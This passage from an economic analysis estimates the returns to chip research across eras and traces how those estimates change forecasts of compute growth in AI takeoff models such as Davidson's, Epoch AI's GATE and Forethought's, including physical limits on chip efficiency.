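|---|---|---|---|
| Constant r | 5.2 | 28% | 9.5-fold |
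| Break at 2005 | 4.3 | 23% | 6.4-fold |
| Steady fall | 4.0 falling to 3.5 | 20% | 5.1-fold |
| Separate r, GPUs | 5.2 | 28% | 9.5-fold |
| Separate r, single processors (speed only) | 1.6 | 9% | 2.0-fold |

The first three predictions differ by less than a factor of two, so an unlucky choice of chip in 2018 or 2026 could make the wrong model look right.

The recent data fit the higher predictions better. Epoch AI's long-run trend for AI chips, a doubling every 2.5 years, is a ninefold improvement over eight years. Its comparison of Nvidia's P100 and GB300 implies a faster improvement, about 25-fold over eight years. Both are well above the prediction of a steady fall. The break model fits better if research grew faster than the table assumes. With cumulative input growing 6.4% a year, an r of 4.3 would also give a doubling every 2.5 years.

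The model with separate returns for each technology fits best, since AI chips have improved much faster than single processors. But it is also the hardest to refute, because it has a different r for every kind of chip. The figure of 5.2 for GPUs comes from data up to 2022, so it is only partly a forecast. A fairer test would need data on research spending for each technology. If r stayed constant within each technology while the industry average changed, the model would explain something the other three cannot.

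A careful estimate of FLOP per dollar in 1990, made in the same way as Davidson's other values, could do more to distinguish a break from a steady fall than another decade of new data. From 2018 onwards, the two models' predictions will not differ by a factor of two until about 2035. For 1990 they already differ about sevenfold, because a steady fall puts more of the progress in the 1970s and 1980s. It implies growth of 73% a year between 1970 and 1990, compared with 63% under a break.

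To tell whether r stayed constant or changed abruptly, analysts would need yearly prices and performance for one class of chip from the 1990s to the 2010s, along with spending on the research behind it. A break in r should appear as a slowdown in the chips' improvement that research spending does not explain.

### The acceleration of the 1990s

Analysts who look for a break in 2005 may find one only because they split the data there. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) reviews methods that avoid this by testing for a break at an unknown date. The analyst compares average growth before and after each possible date, then picks the date that fits best. Trying many dates makes it more likely that one will look important by chance, so the evidence for a break must be stronger than if the analyst had chosen a single date in advance.

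This kind of test finds two breaks in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices from 1987 to 2004, one in the second quarter of 1994 and one in the fourth quarter of 2001. Both are significant at the 5% level. Memory prices show a break at the end of 1995 and weaker evidence of another at the end of 2001. A broader index of chip prices shows only one, in 1995, and the evidence for it is also weak. Because the data end in 2004, these tests could not have detected a break in 2005.

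The table converts the microprocessor price declines to continuously compounded growth rates in what a dollar buys, then divides those rates by the 8.5% growth in Davidson's research input.

| Period | Price decline per year | Continuous growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1994 | 30% | 36% | 4.2 |
| 1994–2001 | 63% | 99% | 11.7 |
| 2001–2004 | 40% | 51% | 6.0 |

Returns after 2001 were much lower than in the late 1990s but higher than before 1994. Flamm (2004) found an earlier slowdown too. Memory prices fell 40% a year in 1975–1985 and 20% a year in 1985–1994, while the annual fall in microprocessor prices slowed from 38% to 27%. Davidson's r of 7.1 is an average over all these changes, so it does not describe a stable period that ended in 2005.

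Prices also reflect profit margins and demand, so their trend can break without a break in technology. The acceleration of the 1990s appears to be partly technological. Byrne and colleagues calculate that Intel took an average of 2.9 years to shrink its smallest features by 30% between 1971 and 1994, and 1.9 years between 1994 and 2004. There is less evidence of a technological slowdown in 2001. Intel's manufacturing cost per transistor on its most advanced chips kept falling about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. The interval between shrinks also stayed at 1.9 years until 2014, so on this measure manufacturing did not slow in 2005 either.

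Growth in processor performance slowed, but the date is uncertain. In Flamm's later study, the performance of Intel desktop chips on the SPEC integer benchmarks grew 58% a year in 1995–2000, about 33% in 2000–2004 and 17% in 2005–2016. These periods largely follow revisions of the benchmark. On the version released in 2000, growth slowed by less than one percentage point after 2004. Some of the apparent break around 2005 may therefore come from the change of test programs.

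Pillai (2013), in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, divides the history differently. The performance of Intel's processors grew 28% a year in 1971–1989, 50% in 1990–2000 and 23% in 2001–2008. Pillai chose these periods himself instead of testing for breaks. He attributes the acceleration to faster innovation by makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and the slowdown to designers getting less performance from each additional transistor.

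In Pillai's model, performance is proportional to

1 / (transistor size)^(1 + 2α)

In the exponent 1 + 2α, the 1 represents the higher speed of smaller transistors, and 2α represents the benefit of having more of them. Under Pollack's rule, α is 0.5, so the exponent is 2. Growth roughly halved after 2000 even though new manufacturing generations arrived at the same pace, so the exponent must have fallen to about 1.

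Pillai's explanation would require α to fall almost to zero, so that more transistors added hardly any performance. But the exponent would also fall to 1 if α stayed at 0.5 and smaller transistors were no longer faster, as happened when Dennard scaling ended. Performance data alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Clock speeds favour the second, but they kept rising until about 2004, several years after Pillai's slowdown begins.

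## Carrying the estimate into an AI takeoff

The record does not show exactly when or why returns changed, but anyone who models an AI takeoff still has to choose a value of r. Using a past value means assuming that each doubling of research will bring as many doublings of FLOP per dollar as it used to. But in a takeoff, AI systems would do much of the research, a doubling of research that once took a decade might take months, and chips would be closer to their physical limits.

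### How forecasters use r

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses an r that starts at 5.2 and falls as chips approach physical limits. Davidson assumes that inputs to chip research grow about 4% a year until AI can readily do 6% of cognitive tasks, and 17% a year after that, because investors will have seen what AI is worth. AI systems then add to the human effort as they learn to do more of the research. In his median results, FLOP per dollar doubles every 3.1 years when AI is ten years from being able to do all cognitive tasks, and every 0.3 years when it is one year away.

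Davidson also varied each assumption from a cautious to an aggressive value to see which ones changed takeoff speed the most. The seven he lists as most important include returns to software research and the penalty for parallel work, which corresponds to λ, but not returns to chip research.

Epoch AI's *GATE* cites the same 5.2 but gets a much lower r. It takes a λ of 0.4 from the Stockfish study by Erdil and colleagues and divides it by 5.2 to get a β of 0.0769. It then multiplies λ by 0.35, assuming that 1% more research spending raises research labour by only 0.35%. This reduces λ to 0.14 but leaves β unchanged, so the model's r is 0.14 divided by 0.0769, or 1.8.

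Davidson estimated the 5.2 from spending, so it already reflects how much labour the money bought. The adjustment would make sense if 5.2 measured the returns to researchers' labour instead. Rescaling both exponents would have kept r at 5.2, with β at 0.027. The best defence of the lower figure is that it is conservative. The paper describes a low λ as a way to get more conservative results if human researchers remain a bottleneck, and users of the model can change both exponents.

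The model's constant θ is set so that FLOP per dollar starts out growing 27.5% a year whatever r is. Without physical limits, research spending would have to grow 15% a year to sustain that rate if r is 1.8, but only 5.3% if r is 5.2.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask whether better chips and automated chip research could drive each other at an increasing pace. They start from an r of about 5 for all research inputs. AI can replace only cognitive work, which they assume makes up 60% of those inputs, so r falls to 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips can train more capable AI systems as well as run more of them. Finally, they reduce it to about 4, because the easiest improvements will already have been made.

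The table applies the same steps to other starting values. The last column leaves out the gain from more capable AI, the largest adjustment.

| Starting r | After counting only cognitive work | After all adjustments | Without the gain from more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 (before 2008) | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 5.0 (Forethought) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 4.3 (2008–2018) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 2.0 (Nvidia's research only) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

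Estimates from either of Davidson's eras put r above 1, the threshold for self-acceleration. It falls below 1 only if research is counted narrowly and more capable AI brings no gain. Yet Davidson and colleagues give about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop would accelerate by itself, which is low for a central estimate of 4. They call the figure very rough, and they lowered r further to reflect the views of experts who think chips are nearing fundamental limits. The 65% also does not account for human obstacles such as regulation.

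Davidson and colleagues add the r values of different feedback loops, so chip research would not have to pass the threshold alone. For example, an r of 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips would be just enough for acceleration. They estimate about a 75% chance that the two loops would accelerate together.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors produces a singularity (infinite output in the model) within six years. This kind of forecast depends less on the returns to chip research than a forecast from a model of chips alone.

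### When people still do the research

The fall in r after Dennard scaling matters most if research funding rises but people continue to do the work. If annual spending on chip research begins to grow 17% a year, as in Davidson's forecast, cumulative input eventually grows at the same rate. FLOP per dollar then grows 121% a year if r is 7.1, doubling about every seven months, and 73% a year if r is 4.3, doubling about every eleven months.

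Cumulative input takes many years to reach that rate. The table starts with cumulative input growing 5.4% a year, as in Davidson's data for 2008–2018.

| Years after funding speeds up | Growth of cumulative input | Growth of FLOP per dollar, r = 7.1 | Growth of FLOP per dollar, r = 4.3 | Total gain, r = 7.1 | Total gain, r = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 38% | 23% | – | – |
| 5 | 8.9% | 63% | 38% | 12-fold | 4.6-fold |
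| 10 | 12.2% | 87% | 52% | 530-fold | 45-fold |
| Eventually | 17% | 121% | 73% | – | – |

After ten years, the two values of r give results that differ by a factor of 12. A forecaster who ignored the delay and applied the 73% rate from the start would make a bigger error, predicting a gain of about 1,500-fold in ten years, which is 33 times too high. Davidson's forecast allows for the delay. He starts from 5% and calculates that cumulative input takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

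A 200-fold improvement takes about 9 years at an r of 7.1 and 13 years at 4.3. The difference of about four years is longer than the forecast's median takeoff, which takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

Davidson based the 17% funding figure partly on the growth of American defence and space research after the Second World War. He thinks spending could instead more than double in a single jump, which would bring faster progress sooner, but he doubts the industry could use that much extra money productively.

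### When AI does all the research

With fully automated research, the growth rate of FLOP per dollar (A) is proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^(1 − 1/r) when λ is 1. Doubling A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). The time needed for a doubling is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

The last column of the table adds up ten successive doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, if the first takes one year.

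| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 5.2 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 4.3 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 |

The fall in r from 7.1 to 4.3 adds only about two months to the time needed for ten doublings, but a further fall to 1.2 would add almost four years. This is because acceleration depends on 1/r, which rises only from 0.14 to 0.23 between Davidson's eras but reaches 1 at the threshold of r = 1. A forecaster who thinks AI will do all chip research therefore gains little by settling what happened to returns in 2005, and has more reason to worry about whether r could approach 1.

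The eras look more different if the forecaster measures acceleration against research instead of chip performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI software, and in its model each 1% increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by (r − 1)%. Applied to chips, the same rule gives increases of 6.1% when r is 7.1 and 3.3% when r is 4.3. But the same research also produces more doublings of performance when r is higher, so the growth rates differ much less at any given level of performance.

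The value of λ affects the result more than the choice of era. With λ included, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If λ is 1, this ratio is 0.55 for an r of 7.1 and 0.59 for an r of 4.3. If λ is 0.5, the ratios rise to 0.74 and 0.77. GATE's exponents give a ratio of 0.96, so ten doublings would shorten the doubling time by only about a third.

### Delays between research and new chips

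The simple model soon becomes unrealistic. If r is 4.3 and the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes three days. But factories need months to introduce better chip technology, and many more months to make enough new chips to matter. For software, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the main delay at about three months, the time it takes to train a new AI system.

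Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one pass through such a loop takes its generation time. He shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, because each generation can bring a larger improvement than the one before.

For example, suppose FLOP per dollar is initially growing 70% a year and each year's research runs on the chips available when the year began. After three years, FLOP per dollar has grown 93-fold if r is 7.1, 39-fold if r is 4.3, 11-fold if r is 2 and 5-fold if r is 1. If researchers could use new chips immediately, the 39-fold gain at an r of 4.3 would take about 1.8 years.

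A delay therefore slows the loop but doesn't stop it. It also makes the difference between eras more visible. After three years, the results differ by a factor of 2.4. Forethought expects delays to shorten as AI improves manufacturing, and expects companies to start with chip designs that existing factories can make. Both would bring the result closer to the simple model, although printing chips would still take time.

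### Research growing faster than ever before

Spending on chip research has grown 4% to 10% a year, and an automated research workforce could grow many times faster. Davidson guesses that an unlimited supply of AI workers, with no additional equipment, would speed up progress in chip research about 100-fold. At that pace, growth of 28% a year would become a doubling every nine days.

Past data are of little use for predicting the effect of such a large change, because research and technology grew too steadily for us to estimate λ. If λ is 1, a 100-fold increase in research raises the pace of progress 100-fold. The pace rises tenfold if λ is 0.5, about sixfold if it is 0.4, and less than twofold at GATE's value of 0.14. All of these values are compatible with the same r, so knowing r precisely would not tell us the size of the initial jump.

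One good reply to this doubt is that AI researchers could work faster as well as in greater numbers. Davidson expects that they might think much faster than people and would not need sleep. Making one researcher twice as fast avoids the duplicated work that adding a second can cause, so the penalty for parallel research could be smaller than it is for people.

The required growth in cumulative research is also within the historical range, even if the pace is unusual. For a 200-fold improvement in FLOP per dollar, cumulative research must reach 3.4 times today's level with r at 4.3, or 2.1 times with r at 7.1. It grew about 45-fold between 1970 and 2018. If the order in which researchers solve problems matters more than how fast they solve them, the past is a reasonable guide to an improvement of that size.

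Past values of r may also include some of the feedback that takeoff models add separately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools. A research dollar therefore bought more computing each year, and the resulting progress raised the measured r. A model that starts with this r and then adds the benefit of better chips counts part of that benefit twice. The size of the overlap is unknown, but it would have to make up more than three quarters of an r of 4.3 for the corrected r to fall below 1.

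### More researchers but the same equipment

Forethought assumes that labour and equipment are fairly good substitutes when it gives cognitive work a 60% share. Each doubling of labour then raises total research input by the same percentage, however scarce equipment becomes.

That corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1. Growiec and colleagues' estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 for American research as a whole would make equipment a tighter constraint. The standard formula for an elasticity of 0.75, with the same 60% starting share, is

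research input = (0.6 × L^(−1/3) + 0.4 × K^(−1/3))^(−3)

L is research labour and K is equipment, both relative to their starting levels. If equipment stays fixed, even unlimited labour can raise research input only about 16-fold. The limit is about 8-fold at an elasticity of 0.7 and 39-fold at 0.8, both well below Davidson's guess of 100-fold.

As labour grows, each further 1% increase adds less to research input. Assuming λ is 1, acceleration stops when that increase adds less than 1/r per cent. With this formula, acceleration stops once labour has grown about 770-fold if r is 7.1, 120-fold if r is 4.3 and 3.4-fold if r is 2. If equipment is scarce, the fall in r after Dennard scaling therefore matters even for fully automated research. If the first AI workforce were already equivalent to 100 times the human one, there would be almost no further acceleration with an r of 4.3.

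The strongest reply is that companies would buy more equipment. In Davidson's model, AI raises economic output, which makes the machinery and other capital used in research grow faster. Robots could eventually make the equipment too, and Forethought gives about an 80% chance that a loop in which AI and robots build more chips would accelerate by itself. But new factories take years to build, so scarce equipment could still slow the early part of a takeoff.

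### How much better chips can get

Even if r is high, chips cannot improve past physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures the remaining room for improvement in operations per joule. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind of chip could improve about 200-fold.

A different kind of chip might go further. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation requires about ten erasures, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed that limit.

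*GATE* allows FLOP per dollar to improve by five orders of magnitude, from 10^18 operations a year per dollar of hardware to 10^23. The paper gets the upper figure by multiplying the best energy efficiency it expects from current chip technology by the electricity a dollar might buy, assuming that electricity becomes ten times cheaper and chips last ten years. It uses the efficiency limit for 4-bit numbers, although its starting figure comes from Nvidia's H100. It calculates that the limit for 16-bit numbers is about 17 times lower, which would remove more than one of the five orders of magnitude. The paper acknowledges that other bottlenecks could limit progress first.

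Smaller transistors can supply only part of the remaining improvement. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* predicts that miniaturisation will stop by the time a transistor's key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres. According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, an industry roadmap once scheduled lines with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 8 nanometres for 2028. The roadmap later delayed them to 2033, but added a half-pitch of 7 nanometres for the year after. The post leaves open whether progress is reaching a plateau or will just take longer.

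Limits can slow progress well before chips reach them. GATE multiplies the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by

(log maximum − log current level) / (log maximum − log starting level)

This factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 when chips have covered half of the remaining orders of magnitude. With this factor added to the fully automated loop, progress initially speeds up only if λ − β is greater than 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the total possible improvement.

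If λ is 1 and chips can improve 200-fold, r has to exceed about 1.2, rather than 1, for growth to accelerate. The growth rate then peaks at about 7.7 times its starting value if r is 7.1 and 5.3 times if r is 4.3. Both peaks come after chips have improved between 50- and 65-fold. If chips can instead improve by 6.5 orders of magnitude and r is 4.3, the calculated peak is more than 3,000 times the starting rate. Production delays would prevent anything close to that, but the remaining room for improvement appears to matter far more than which era's r a forecaster uses.

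GATE's treatment of λ also affects whether progress speeds up or slows. With its exponents, λ − β is 0.063, below the 0.087 needed for progress to speed up when five orders of magnitude remain, so progress in this simple loop would slow from the start. If GATE had rescaled both exponents and kept r at 5.2, λ − β would be 0.113, and progress would speed up until chips were about 14 times as good. The full GATE model includes software, the wider economy and a planner who chooses research spending, so its results need not follow the same pattern.

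The best reply to worries about physical limits is that the remaining two orders of magnitude allow about seven more doublings of performance, or almost eight if the figure is 200-fold. That is more than the 6.5 doublings of GPU performance per dollar between 2006 and 2022. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* also argues that claimed limits on device scaling have often been too pessimistic. But past returns came from improving silicon transistors and the chips built from them. Getting close to Landauer's limit would probably take a different technology, and neither the 7.1 nor the 4.3 estimate is good evidence of the returns to research on it.
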